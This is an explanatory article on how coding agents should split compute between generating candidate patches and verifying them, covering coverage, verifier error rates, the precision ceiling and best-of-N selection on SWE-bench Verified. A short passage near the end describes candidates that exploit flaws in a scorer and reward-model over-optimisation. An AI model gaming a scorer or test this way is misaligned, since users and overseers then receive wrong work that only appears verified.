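# Checking Patches or Generating More of Them: How Coding Agents Should Spend Test-Time Compute

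## What is being traded when an agent checks patches instead of writing more?

A coding agent is a program that lets a large language model read files, edit them and run commands in a software repository until it has a change to submit. In research, the usual task is issue resolution, where the agent is given a user's plain-language bug report or feature request and must produce a patch, a set of code edits that resolves it. The agent can attempt the same issue many times and arrive at different patches, so whoever runs it can generate several and submit only one. Generating candidate patches and choosing between them draw on the same compute budget.

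### From issue to patch

An agent consists of a language model and the ordinary software around it, variously called the scaffold, framework or harness. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) builds a plain harness that follows the common pattern. In each turn, the model writes some reasoning and requests an action, such as reading or editing a file, searching the code or running a shell command. The harness carries out the action and returns the output to the model as an observation.

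*Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* (Majgaonkar, Fei and colleagues, 2025) divides an attempt into five phases. The agent looks for the relevant files and functions (diagnosis), tries to trigger the reported bug (reproduction), forms a hypothesis and a plan, makes the first substantial edit (implementation), and tests the result (verification). If a test fails, the agent goes through the phases again. The full record of reasoning, commands, outputs and edits is called the trajectory, and the code change at its end is a candidate patch.

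Trajectories of similar length can differ in most other ways. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (Mehtiyev and Assunção, 2026) compares two runs on a one-line bug in Django, a Python web framework, where a formatting function lost precision on decimal numbers. Both runs used the same scaffold and took 36 or 37 actions. With Claude 4 Sonnet, the agent browsed the code, reproduced the bug, made a single edit, checked it several times and solved the issue. With GPT-4, it found the right file but edited it repeatedly, produced 28 syntax errors and never ran the project's tests.

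Two runs of the same model can also diverge. A language model assigns probabilities to the next token (a word or a piece of one), and the software usually draws from them at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) ran three models in two scaffolds at two temperature settings, ten times each on 500 issues, which gave 60,000 trajectories. For one of the models, DeepSWE-preview, the median pair of runs had diverged by the fifth token at its usual temperature. At temperature zero, where the model should always take the most likely token, the median pair still diverged by token 56. Rounding errors in parallel arithmetic and the way servers batch requests can change which token is chosen when the top candidates are nearly tied.

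After that the difference grows, because everything the model writes depends on what it has already written. On another Django issue, two runs at temperature zero shared their first 93 tokens. At the 94th, one run wrote "search", to look for a class, and the other wrote "check", to look at the source code. The first run then searched a single file and put the new method in the wrong place, which broke the syntax. The second searched a whole directory, found the right place and solved the issue.

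This variation makes agents harder to compare, but it also gives users a chance to solve more issues by running an agent several times. Bjarnason and colleagues found that DeepSWE-preview, run in the R2E-Gym scaffold, solved an average of 34.4% of issues in a single run. Over five runs, it solved 52.9% at least once but only 15.5% every time.

### Test-time compute

Test-time compute is the computation a model uses when it answers, rather than during training. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (2026) distinguishes two forms. In the sequential form, the model reasons, revises or interacts for longer. In the parallel form, it generates several candidates, and a verifier or selection rule chooses among them. *SWE-Master* (2026) applies both to software agents. It tests the sequential form by raising the limit on an agent's interaction turns from 25 to 150, and the parallel form by generating several trajectories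 for each issue and selecting one patch.

Agents check patches both while writing them and while choosing among them, so the boundary between generation and selection is a little blurred. In *CodeMonkeys* (Ehrlich, Brown and colleagues, 2025), the model writes a test script alongside every edit and revises the two together. Once ten such attempts have finished, the system runs all ten scripts against all ten edits and uses the results to narrow the field. Each script therefore helps to write one patch and then to judge the others. A workable rule is to count the compute spent on testing as part of generation until a patch is final, and as part of selection after that.

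*Agentic Software Issue Resolution with Large Language Models* (Jiang, Lo and Liu, 2025), a survey of 242 studies, lists patch selection as a separate phase after localization, repair and patch validation.

### How SWE-bench Verified scores a patch

Most of the evidence on this trade-off comes from one benchmark, which is derived from SWE-bench. To build SWE-bench, Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) collected about 90,000 pull requests, which are proposed code changes, from 12 popular Python repositories. They kept those that the maintainers had merged, that resolved a reported issue and that changed the project's tests. Then they ran the tests before and after each human fix and kept only the tasks in which at least one test went from failing to passing, which left 2,294.

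Some of these tasks were unfair because their issue descriptions were vague or their tests required details nobody had mentioned. For the Verified version, 93 software developers screened 1,699 of the tasks, with three people reviewing each one, and OpenAI released 500 that passed (*Introducing SWE-bench Verified*, 2024).

For each of the 500, the agent receives the issue text and the repository as it stood before the fix. When the agent has submitted its patch, the benchmark applies it and runs two groups of tests:

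- The fail-to-pass tests fail on the original code and pass after the human fix. They check whether the patch cures the reported problem.
- The pass-to-pass tests pass both before and after the human fix. They check whether the patch has broken behaviour that used to work.

The patch counts as resolving the issue only if every test in both groups passes, but it need not resemble the human one. Below, "correct" means meeting this standard, although Epoch AI now labels its *SWE-bench Verified* page "Flawed".

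Neither the agent nor the procedure that chooses among its patches may see the benchmark's tests. Running the hidden tests on ten candidates and submitting whichever passed would be cheating. The procedure has to choose using the issue text, the code, the trajectory, the tests already in the repository, and any new tests the system writes.

Scores in this field date quickly. The best model in the original SWE-bench paper, Claude 2, resolved 1.96% of the issues. Seven months later, *SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024) reached 12.5% by giving a model tools to navigate, edit and test a repository. Jiang and colleagues report that agents built on Claude Fable 5 resolve 80.3% of SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark. Many of the experiments on selection used much weaker models. The relation between their solve rates carries over to current agents, but the absolute rates are of little use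 for judging those agents.

### Coverage, selection and the gap between them

Coverage is the share of issues for which at least one of *k* candidates is correct. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, used the word for repeated sampling from language models, and many papers write pass@k for the same quantity. Researchers usually estimate it from a larger pool of attempts. If an agent has made *m* attempts at an issue and *c* of them are correct, the chance that a random set of *k* attempts contains a correct one is

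1 − C(m − c, k) / C(m, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to pick b items out of a. With ten attempts, two of them correct, a random three contain a correct patch 53% of the time. Averaging over all issues gives pass@k.

Coverage is the share of issues for which the agent generated at least one correct patch, and it can be measured only with the hidden tests. The selected solve rate, or Best@k, is the share of issues solved by the one patch the user receives. Coverage minus the selected solve rate is the selection gap, the share of issues where the agent generated a correct patch but the system submitted an incorrect one. *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym* (Pan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports both rates for a fine-tuned open model on SWE-bench Verified. With 16 attempts per issue, coverage was 42.8% and the selected solve rate was 32.0%, a gap of 10.8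 percentage points.

A verifier chooses among the candidate patches. It can be any procedure that accepts, scores or compares them without access to the hidden tests. An execution-free verifier runs no code. For example, the one Pan and colleagues trained reads the issue, the trajectory and the code change, and returns a probability that the attempt succeeded. An execution-based verifier runs code, usually tests. A reproduction test should fail on the original code and pass once the bug is fixed, while a regression test checks that older behaviour still works. These do the same jobs as the benchmark's two groups of tests, but the system has to find or write them without seeing the hidden ones.

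Verifiers can reject correct patches and accept wrong ones, so two rates describe them. The true-accept rate is the probability that a verifier accepts a correct patch, and the false-accept rate is the probability that it accepts a wrong one. A verifier that returns a score also has these rates once it has a threshold for accepting patches.

The following invented example has four issues, with three candidate patches for each. Each cell shows whether the patch passes the hidden tests, then whether the verifier accepts it. The system submits the first patch that the verifier accepts.

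| Issue | Patch A | Patch B | Patch C | Submitted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | correct, accepted | correct, accepted | wrong, rejected | A | solved |
| 2 | wrong, rejected | correct, accepted | wrong, rejected | B | solved |
| 3 | wrong, accepted | wrong, rejected | correct, rejected | A | not solved |
| 4 | wrong, rejected | wrong, accepted | wrong, rejected | B | not solved |

Three of the four issues have a correct candidate, so coverage is 75%. The submitted patches solve two issues, so the selected solve rate is 50% and the selection gap is 25 points. The verifier accepts three of the four correct patches, a true-accept rate of 75%, and two of the eight wrong patches, a false-accept rate of 25%. Picking patches at random would solve a third of the issues on average, so even this mediocre verifier improves on random selection.

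The user receives a wrong patch on both issue 3 and issue 4, but the two failures need different remedies. A better verifier would have been enough to solve issue 3, but on issue 4 all three patches were wrong. Even a perfect verifier would have rejected them all and left the score unchanged. That rejection is still useful if it prompts another attempt, but the additional compute then goes to generation.

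Generating a fourth candidate might not resolve issue 4 either. Suppose patch D is correct and the verifier accepts it. The system would still submit patch B, which is wrong but was also accepted, because it comes earlier in the queue. If the system instead picked at random among accepted patches, it would submit D half the time.

### Two factors, one budget

The example follows a rule that Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, uses to organise the whole problem:

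P(success) = P(a correct candidate exists) × P(a correct candidate is selected, given that one exists)

This identity holds for any agent and verifier, because a system can submit a correct patch only if it has one. The first factor is coverage, and in the table the product is 3/4 × 2/3 = 1/2. Generating more candidates can raise coverage, while further checking of a fixed set of candidates can raise only the second factor.

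With ten candidate patches per issue, Ehrlich and colleagues' CodeMonkeys had 69.8% coverage and solved 57.4% of issues after selection, so it picked a correct patch for about 82% of the issues where it had one. Random choice from the same candidates would have solved 45.8% of all issues, or 66% of those with a correct candidate. Perfect selection would have raised the system's solve rate by 12.4 points. The remaining 30.2% of issues had no correct candidate, so solving them would have required different patches.

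Generating more candidates also fails on some issues. Mehtiyev and Assunção examined 19 agents on the 500 issues and found 55 that none of them solved. Iyengar counted 26 that none of 175 submitted systems solved. Checking or generating more patches for such issues is a poor use of compute, at least until a better model comes along.

Generating more candidates can raise the first factor while lowering the second. In Pan and colleagues' results, going from eight candidates to sixteen raised coverage from 37.8% to 42.8% and the solve rate after selection from 29.8% to 32.0%. Dividing the solve rate by coverage shows that the verifier picked a correct patch in about 75% of the cases where one existed, down from 79%, so the solve rate rose by less than half as much as coverage.

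Attempts and checks also draw on the same budget. Suppose an attempt costs $1 and a check on one patch costs 25 cents. Ten dollars then buys ten attempts with no checks, eight attempts with one check each, or five attempts with four checks each. (Measuring the budget in tokens or waiting time can change how these options rank.) Ten attempts with no selection would be a waste, since a random pick from ten is no better on average than a single run. Some checking is therefore always worth having once there is more than one candidate, and the dispute is about how much.

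Moving compute from generation to checking raises the solve rate when the proportional gain in selection accuracy exceeds the proportional loss of coverage. Take a system with 70% coverage that picks a correct patch 80% of the time when one is available, for a solve rate of 56%. If generating fewer candidates cuts coverage to 65%, the extra checks must raise selection accuracy to just over 86% to break even. Whether they can depends on how many correct patches the dropped candidates would have contributed and how much new information the extra checks provide.

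Published gains from best-of-N selection don't by themselves show whether compute is better spent on checking patches or generating more. *SWE-World* (2026), for instance, raised its solve rate on SWE-bench Verified from 55.0% with one candidate to 68.2% with eight, using a model that predicts test results without running the tests. Two older verifiers reached only 59.4% and 59.6% with eight. A good verifier evidently helps a lot here, but the eight-candidate system also used the compute for eight attempts, and the comparison between verifiers didn't reduce the number of candidates to offset the compute used by the better one.

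A fair test of checking patches against generating more of them uses the same model and the same total compute in two systems. One uses most of its compute to generate candidates and little to choose among them. The other generates fewer candidates and checks them more thoroughly. If the second solves as many issues as the first, checking is as effective as generating the additional candidates, and if it solves more, checking is more effective.

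## How much does each further candidate patch add?

The first few candidate patches usually add a lot of coverage, and later ones add steadily less. How fast the gains shrink depends mostly on how much the issues vary in difficulty.

### Coverage of a single issue

Suppose an agent has a probability p of writing a correct patch for a particular issue, and that its attempts are independent. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, and N attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^N. The chance that at least one is correct is therefore

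1 − (1 − p)^N.

With p at 30%, coverage is 66% after three attempts and 94% after eight. The Nth attempt adds coverage only if it succeeds and all the earlier ones failed, which has probability p(1 − p)^(N−1). In this example, each attempt adds 70% as much as the one before.

An eighth attempt adds very little on an easy issue, because one of the first seven has almost certainly succeeded. On a very hard issue, where each attempt has a 1% chance of success, it raises the chance of getting at least one correct patch by less than a percentage point. The gain is largest when each attempt has a one in eight chance of success, and is then only about five percentage points.

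### Why the average solve rate misleads

Benchmarks report an average solve rate over many issues, and it is tempting to put that average into the formula. Suppose an agent always solves half of its issues and never solves the other half. Its average is 50%, so the formula gives 99.9% coverage after ten attempts, but the true figure is still 50%. The correct method is to work out coverage for each issue and then take the average:

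coverage = average over issues of [1 − (1 − p)^N].

For any N above one, this is lower than the figure for a set of equally hard issues with the same average solve rate.

Iyengar shows the size of the error with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an older open model, on 128 problems from the mathematics benchmark MATH. On average, the model solves a problem in 27% of its tries. If all the problems were equally hard, ten tries at each would solve 96% of them. The figure calculated from each problem's measured solve rate is only 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128.

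Coding agents show the same pattern. *SWE-Trail* (2026), a paper on collecting training data for such agents, examines five independent attempts at each issue in a set. One attempt solved 58.4 issues on average, and the next four added 13.1, 8.0, 5.1 and 3.4. The second attempt added 22% as much as the first, while the third, fourth and fifth each added 61%, 64% and 67% as much as the attempt before. If all the issues were equally hard, these percentages would be the same. Here the first attempt solves most of the easy issues, and the gains from later attempts on the rest are small but shrink more slowly.

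### The coverage curve in *Large Language Monkeys*

AlphaCode, an earlier system for competitive programming, kept improving with up to a million samples per problem. *Large Language Monkeys* measured such gains across several tasks, models and sample budgets. Brown and colleagues ran DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct up to 250 times per issue on SWE-bench Lite, a subset of SWE-bench. Coverage, the share of issues solved by at least one attempt, rose from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250. The best single-attempt system at the time solved 43%.

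They found that many of their curves roughly fit an exponentiated power law,

coverage ≈ exp(a·k^b),

where k is the number of attempts and a and b are constants fitted to the data, both negative for a rising curve. A curve through the two SWE-bench Lite figures has a ≈ −1.84 and b ≈ −0.21. It predicts 27% coverage at five attempts, and the measured figure was 29.6%. It also shows how expensive the later gains are: if the curve continued to hold, 80% coverage would take more than 20,000 attempts per issue.

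In the experiment, five attempts per issue with the DeepSeek model cost $10.80 for the whole benchmark and produced at least one correct patch for 29.6% of issues. A single attempt per issue with Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost $51 and solved 26.7%. The 29.6% is coverage, which relies on the benchmark's own tests to pick out the correct patches. A user would get that result only with a perfect verifier, and the $10.80 doesn't include the cost of checking.

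For any single problem, the chance that every attempt fails shrinks exponentially with the number of attempts, much faster than the power law for the average failure rate across problems. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) attributes the slower decline of the average to a long tail of problems with solve rates close to zero. As attempts accumulate, the easier problems get solved and the average increasingly reflects this tail.

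If p were spread evenly between 0 and 1 across issues, the share of issues still without a correct patch after N attempts would be exactly 1/(N + 1). That is 11% after eight attempts and 6% after sixteen, so halving the misses takes about twice as many attempts. More generally, Iyengar shows that if the density of issues near p = 0 is proportional to p^(α−1), the share of misses eventually falls in proportion to N^(−α). If α is one half, halving the misses then takes four times as many attempts.

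### Issues that more sampling cannot reach

The fitted curve always approaches 100% as the number of attempts grows. Real coverage can stop short of that. Sunkaraneni, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models*, prove that average coverage approaches

1 − P(p = 0),

that is, one minus the share of issues on which the agent has no chance at all. They call these issues blind spots. Further attempts by the same agent cannot reduce this floor under the failure rate.

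Brown and colleagues point out that a model which gives every sequence of tokens some probability would solve every problem with unlimited samples, so a model's chance may never be exactly zero. In practice, a chance of one in a billion is no more useful than zero. In their experiments, the Pythia models, a family of small open models, solved none of the competitive programming problems in CodeContests even with 10,000 samples each. But Llama-3-8B-Instruct covered 98.4% of its MATH problems with 10,000 samples, so it eventually solved nearly all of the 44 that it "almost never" solves. Nobody will run a coding agent 10,000 times on one bug, so in software repair the problems a model almost never solves are usually as far out of reach as those it never solves.

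A run of failures cannot show which kind of issue the agent is facing. If p is 10%, eight attempts all fail 43% of the time. Sunkaraneni and colleagues therefore treat the share of issues with no correct patch after N attempts as an upper bound on the floor. Even after the curve flattens, the floor may be lower than this bound, but a few more attempts would add little. In their experiment with GPT-5.4 nano, going from eight candidates to sixteen raised coverage by 0.2 points.

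There is little data on many runs of one coding agent, so Iyengar instead used the published results of 175 different systems on SWE-bench Verified, counting each system as one attempt. No system solved 26 of the issues, and fewer than 5% of the systems solved another 41. Iyengar then tried to predict the coverage of the other systems from 16 chosen at random. The formula with a single average solve rate was off by 8.4 points on average, compared with 2.6 for a method that estimates the spread of difficulty and allows for unsolvable issues, and 1.7 for a power law.

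The pool is weaker evidence about repeated runs of one agent, because its systems use different models and scaffolds. But it does show that the floor depends on the agent. When the sample was the 16 oldest systems, every method underestimated coverage, because newer systems solved issues the old ones couldn't.

### What eight runs of one agent produced

In *Kozuchi Agent*, Bahrami, Kimura and colleagues (2026) ran an agent built on Qwen3.5-27B, an open-weight model, eight times on each SWE-bench Verified issue. Individual runs solved between 334 and 343 issues, with a mean of 338.6. Together, the eight runs solved 408 different issues.

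If all issues had been equally hard, a solve rate of 67.7% would have produced at least one correct patch for nearly every issue in eight runs. Actual coverage was 81.6%. The table shows how the 4,000 candidates were distributed. The number of correct candidates in the middle row is calculated from the mean.

| Runs that solved the issue | Issues | Candidates | Correct candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
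| All eight | 234 | 1,872 | 1,872 |
| One to seven | 174 | 1,392 | about 837 |
| None | 92 | 736 | 0 |

The last seven runs produced 3,500 candidates and raised coverage by about 69 issues, or one issue for every 50 candidates. Each candidate takes a lot of compute to generate, with the median attempt using 490 model calls and 6.2 million input tokens.

Most of the extra candidates had no chance of raising coverage. Of the 3,500 extra candidates, 1,638 went to issues that every run solved, about 732 to issues in the middle row that the first run had typically solved already, and 644 to issues that no run solved. The remaining 486 or so (14%) went to issues where the first run failed and a later one succeeded.

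Extra correct patches can still make selection easier. On the 234 issues in the top row, any choice is right. On the 174 in the middle row, about 60% of the candidates are correct, so a random choice has reasonable odds of being right and a verifier has several chances to recognise a good patch. A verifier is much more likely to miss a single correct patch among seven wrong ones.

An agent could save compute by stopping early on easy issues and giving up on hopeless ones. Bahrami and colleagues suggest adapting the number of candidates to the issue, but they haven't tested it. The table is based on hidden tests that a working system doesn't have, so the system needs a verifier to decide whether its first patch is good enough.

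The middle row also varies between models with similar average scores. *CWE-bench* (2026), a benchmark of 250 tasks in which agents repair security flaws, gave each agent four attempts per task. GPT-6 Astra passed all four on 138 tasks and had mixed results on 44. Claude Opus 5.5 passed all four on 132 and had mixed results on 66. Their single-attempt rates were within three points of each other, but over four attempts Opus solved 79.2% of the tasks at least once and Astra 72.8%. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had a single-attempt rate 6.6 points below Astra's, but it had mixed results on 92 tasks and finished slightly ahead of Astra after four attempts, at 73.6%. A more consistent agent can therefore be the better choice for a single attempt but gain less from retries.

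### Why attempts repeat each other

Two runs of the same model can diverge within a few tokens and still produce much the same patch. In the Kozuchi runs, an average of 5.59 of the eight patches per issue were distinct, and the rest were exact copies.

Different patches can also share the same mistake. Mohsin, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably*, recorded where an agent built on Qwen3-Coder-30B made its edits. Over eight attempts at an issue, it wrote an average of 5.77 distinct patches but edited only 1.41 distinct locations. In one illustration, the agent keeps editing `lib/ascii.py` while the defect is in `lib/utils.py`, so rewording the edit can't fix it.

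Repetition does no harm when the attempts agree on the right place. *SWE-Trail* measures the share of the files changed across five attempts that a single attempt already covers. This share was 90.0% on issues that the agent always solved, as one would expect. It was still 80.1% on issues that the agent never solved, so the later attempts mostly returned to files where earlier ones had failed.

Varying the agent's instructions helps more than repeating ordinary attempts. Mohsin and colleagues ran the agent under eight sets of instructions. Under one, it used ordinary engineering judgment. Under another, it had to write a failing test before changing any code, and under a third, it described the required behaviour as concrete scenarios. Under others, it worked in small, separately tested steps. Together the eight runs solved 305 of the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified. Eight ordinary attempts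 by the same model solved about 239, based on the rates reported for two subsets of the benchmark. The compute budgets differed, so the 66-issue advantage is a rough estimate.

The 305 is again coverage. A single ordinary attempt solved 189 issues, so perfect selection among the eight differently instructed runs would solve 116 more, while 195 issues had no correct patch to select. These counts don't really support the inference Mohsin and colleagues draw from the 305, that selection limits performance more than generation does.

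Forcing the agent to look in more places worked less well. When it ranked the likely locations in advance and tried each once, it resolved 210 issues, slightly fewer than the 213 from blind retries. Banning a location only after running the code had shown an attempt there to be wrong resolved 225, but another baseline of independent retries resolved 221 with almost the same number of agent steps. Trying more locations seems to help little if the new ones are poor guesses. The agent needs some evidence that its first location was wrong, and getting that evidence is a form of checking.

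### Mixing models

Using a second model is another way to get different patches. It helps to the extent that the second model can fix issues that the first one fails to fix.

Suppose model A solves half the issues 60% of the time and never solves the other half. Eight attempts by A cover 50% of all issues. Model B is much weaker overall, solving the first half 10% of the time and the second half 20% of the time. Replacing four of A's attempts with four of B's raises coverage to 79%. Model C has the same average as B, but it solves the first half 30% of the time and never solves the second half. Replacing four of A's attempts with four of C's leaves coverage just under 50%.

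Iyengar gives the general condition, assuming a perfect verifier. Moving part of a budget of N attempts from A to B raises coverage if and only if

E[w·log(1 − p_B)] < E[w·log(1 − p_A)], where w = (1 − p_A)^N

and E is the average over issues. The weight w is the chance that all N of A's attempts fail. It is close to zero on issues that A solves easily, so B's performance there hardly counts.

Real models tend to resemble C more than B. Gemma-7B, for example, struggles with mostly the same MATH problems as Llama-3-8B-Instruct. How often one model solves a given problem has a correlation of 0.80 with how often the other does, and 38 of the 128 problems defeat both models more than 95% of the time. Mixing the two added 1.6 points, compared with the five it would have added if their failures were independent.

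Stronger and more recent agents also fail on many of the same tasks, though combining them still solves more. On *CWE-bench*, agents using Claude Opus 5.5, Muse Wonder and Gemini 4 Argon each passed between 193 and 198 of the 250 tasks with four attempts per task, and together they passed 226. If their failures had been independent, only two or three tasks would have defeated all three agents, but 24 did. The combined figure also uses twelve attempts per task, so some of the gain might have come from giving a single agent more attempts.

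In an earlier experiment, the Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab added the patches submitted by four leading systems of the time to the ten candidates per issue from its own CodeMonkeys system. Coverage on SWE-bench Verified rose from 69.8% to 80.8%, a large gain for so few extra patches. The selected solve rate rose by less, from 57.4% to 66.2%, though this was still above the 62.8% that the best of the four systems achieved alone. The selection gap widened from 12.4 points to 14.6 because the selector missed some of the correct patches from the other systems.

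## What happens when an imperfect verifier chooses among many candidates?

Each extra candidate is another chance for the agent to write a correct patch, but also for the verifier to accept a wrong one. If the verifier sometimes accepts wrong patches, the selected solve rate levels off below coverage as candidates are added, and with some selection methods it falls.

### The precision ceiling

Suppose each attempt at a single issue produces a correct patch with probability p. The verifier accepts a correct patch with probability t (the true-accept rate) and a wrong one with probability f (the false-accept rate). The system generates N independent candidates, checks each one once and submits one of the accepted patches at random. If the verifier accepts none, the system submits nothing, which counts as a failure.

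A candidate is both correct and accepted with probability

a = tp,

and it is accepted at all, rightly or wrongly, with probability

s = a + f(1 − p).

The chance that the verifier accepts at least one of the N candidates is 1 − (1 − s)^N. An accepted candidate is correct with probability a/s, however many others the verifier accepts. The chance of submitting a correct patch is therefore

S_N = (a/s) · (1 − (1 − s)^N).

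Iyengar proves this formula, along with a longer version for candidates from several models. Only the second factor depends on N, and it approaches one as N grows, so the success rate rises towards a/s but never exceeds it. This limit is the precision ceiling, because a/s is the verifier's precision, the share of accepted patches that are correct. Submitting the first accepted patch gives the same success rate as choosing an accepted patch at random, because the candidates are already in random order.

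The table shows an invented example with p = 0.4 and t = 0.8.

| Candidates | Coverage | Success with f = 0.30 | Success with f = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 32% | 32% |
| 2 | 64% | 48% | 51% |
| 4 | 87% | 60% | 69% |
| 8 | 98% | 64% | 77% |
| No limit | 100% | 64% | 78% |

With f at 0.30, a is 0.32 and s is 0.50, so the ceiling is 64%. Halving f to 0.15 lowers s to 0.41 and raises the ceiling to 78%. With four candidates, the better verifier picks a patch that solves the issue 69% of the time, more often than the worse one does with any number of candidates.

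With a single candidate, checking lowers the success rate from 40% to 32%, because the verifier rejects a fifth of the correct patches and the system has nothing else to submit. Iyengar found the same effect with a 32-billion-parameter R2E-Gym agent on SWE-bench Verified. A single run solved 32.5% of issues, but only 25.1% when the system withheld patches that a language model scored below 0.5. A system can avoid this loss by submitting a rejected patch when it has no accepted one. In the example with f = 0.30, that brings the single-candidate rate back to 40% but adds only one point with four candidates. (Submitting nothing may still be better if a wrong patch would do harm.)

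The ceiling is easier to interpret as odds. With many candidates, the odds that the submitted patch is correct are

p/(1 − p) × t/f.

The verifier therefore affects the ceiling only through the ratio t/f. A stricter verifier with t = 0.4 and f = 0.15 has the same 64% ceiling as one with t = 0.8 and f = 0.30, but needs more candidates to approach it. With four candidates, the stricter verifier reaches 44%, compared with 60% for the other, and with sixteen it reaches 63%. A large enough budget can make up for the good patches it rejects, but accepting more bad patches lowers the ceiling unless t rises in proportion.

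The other term, p/(1 − p), makes the ceiling much lower on hard issues. If p is 10%, the verifier with t = 0.8 and f = 0.30 has a ceiling of only 23%, even though coverage approaches 100%. Using the average solve rate therefore overestimates the ceiling, as it does coverage. If p is 70% for half of the issues and 10% for the other half, the average p is again 40%, but the average ceiling is about 55%.

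The ceiling matters little while N is small and the verifier rarely accepts wrong patches. Iyengar shows that false acceptances reduce the success rate by at most N × f, compared with a verifier that has the same t but never accepts a wrong patch. With four candidates and f at 1%, the loss is at most four percentage points. A trial with few candidates can mislead about a larger run because the success rate is still rising at that point.

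Iyengar tested the formula on this problem, using two to six R2E-Gym runs per issue to predict the selected solve rate with up to 16 runs. The formula's predictions were off by 2.7 points on average, compared with 6.7 for a power law fitted to the same runs. That was with t and f allowed to differ between issues. With one pair of rates for the whole benchmark, the error rose to 5.4 points because the language model was more lenient on easy issues.

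The formula also assumes that the verifier's mistakes on different candidates for an issue are independent. A system that writes one test and runs it on every candidate breaks this assumption, because a test that misses the bug can pass every wrong patch. Iyengar also warns that duplicate candidates could bias the formula at large N.

### Evidence from short programming tasks

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) were the first to state this limit, in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*. They used HumanEval and MBPP, two benchmarks of short Python tasks that also have extended versions with many more tests. They used the original tests as the verifier and the extended tests to check whether a solution was really correct. One HumanEval task required a function that returns only the positive numbers in a list. One wrong solution converted decimals to integers but passed the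 original tests because they contained only integers.

For each model, the researchers sampled at least 200 solutions per HumanEval task and 50 per MBPP task. They then estimated the accuracy the model would reach if it could keep trying until a solution passed the original tests. For several models, this estimate was below GPT-4o's single-attempt accuracy, which means no amount of resampling would let them catch up. Solutions that passed the original tests were more likely to be wrong if they came from weaker models, mostly because of a subset of tasks with poor tests.

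Stroebl and colleagues also asked how many attempts are worth making when a wrong solution does harm. They gave a correct submission a value of 1, a wrong one a cost of c, and no submission a value of 0. Under the formula above, the expected value on a single issue is

[a/s − c(1 − a/s)] · (1 − (1 − s)^N).

The term in square brackets does not depend on N, so on any one issue, more candidates either always help or always hurt. They help if the verifier's precision exceeds c/(1 + c), which is 80% when a wrong patch does four times as much harm as a correct one does good. Neither verifier in the table reaches 80%, so the best number of attempts in that case would be zero.

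The best number of attempts can be finite and above zero when tasks differ in difficulty, because later attempts go mostly to hard tasks, where an accepted solution is more likely to be wrong. In the HumanEval experiment, with a penalty of 4 for a wrong solution, the best number was five or fewer for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models shown, even with free computation. At lower penalties it varied more, and it could be much higher for the Code Llama models. Stroebl and colleagues do not estimate how much harm a wrong solution does in practice, so their results do not establish how many attempts a working system should make.

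Iyengar later used the same released samples to measure f directly, as the share of wrong solutions that pass the original tests. On HumanEval, f rose from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B, an old, weak model, to 31% for GPT-4o. The rank correlation between single-attempt accuracy and f was 0.97 across 17 models on HumanEval and 0.95 across ten models on MBPP. On CodeContests, the three models tested ranked in the same order on both measures.

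The two papers measure different things, though Iyengar presents the result as a replication. Stroebl and colleagues measured the share of passing solutions that are wrong, and found it higher for weak models. Iyengar measured how often wrong solutions pass, which happens more with strong models. Both findings can be true because strong models write fewer wrong solutions. Suppose the weak model solves 10% of tasks and the strong one 85%, and the tests never reject a correct solution. With the two values of f above, 88% of the weak model's accepted solutions are correct, compared with 95% of the strong model's.

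A strong model's mistakes are presumably subtler and more often involve cases the tests don't cover. A test suite's false-accept rate measured on last year's agent therefore probably underestimates the rate for this year's, and some of the benefit of a better agent is lost.

A verifier that returns a score is easier to adjust than pass/fail tests, which have no threshold to reset. Iyengar used 19 reward models (models trained to score answers) to compare wrong answers from the 70-billion and 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 models on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. At a fixed threshold, the larger model's wrong answers passed more often than the smaller model's under 16 of the 19 reward models. After Iyengar reset each threshold so that 90% of each model's correct answers passed, the larger model's wrong answers passed more often under only nine.

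### Choosing the highest score

Many systems submit the candidate with the highest score instead of choosing at random among those above a threshold. Success then depends on how reliable the very highest scores are. If ties are impossible, the probability that the winner is correct is

P_N = N · p · E[H(Y)^(N−1)],

where Y is the score of a randomly drawn correct candidate, H(y) is the chance that any given candidate scores below y, and E is the average over Y. Each of the N candidates could be the winner, and to win correctly it must be correct and outscore the other N − 1. As N grows, the winning score moves towards the top of the range, so P_N approaches the share of correct patches among candidates with the very highest scores. That share can be higher or lower than the precision among all accepted patches.

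Choosing the highest-scoring of many candidates can even succeed less often than making a single attempt. Suppose 1% of candidates get the top score and only 30% of them are correct, perhaps because they exploit a flaw in the scorer. Another 29% get the next score, and 85% of those are correct. The remaining 70% score lower and are correct 21.5% of the time. A random candidate is then correct 40% of the time. Choosing the highest score, with ties broken at random, raises this to 68% with four candidates and 78% with eleven. Beyond that, success falls because larger samples are more likely to include a top-scoring candidate, which is usually wrong. The success rate is 50% with a hundred candidates and approaches 30% as more are added. Choosing at random among candidates with either of the two highest scores has a ceiling of 83%, and its success rate never declines as candidates are added.

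The example also shows why results with a few candidates reveal little about results with many. *ROC-N-Reroll* (Dorner et al., 2026) proves that results at low compute generally cannot predict results at high compute. On a given problem, the accuracy of best-of-N depends on the shape of the verifier's ROC curve, which plots the true-accept rate against the false-accept rate as the threshold varies. With few candidates, accuracy depends on the whole curve, but with many it depends mainly on the end where the threshold is strictest.

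*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* and other work on reward models call the eventual decline over-optimisation. A common explanation, given in *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), is that the scorer makes mistakes on candidates unlike its training data. A larger pool contains more such candidates, and picking the highest score favours any that the scorer overrates.

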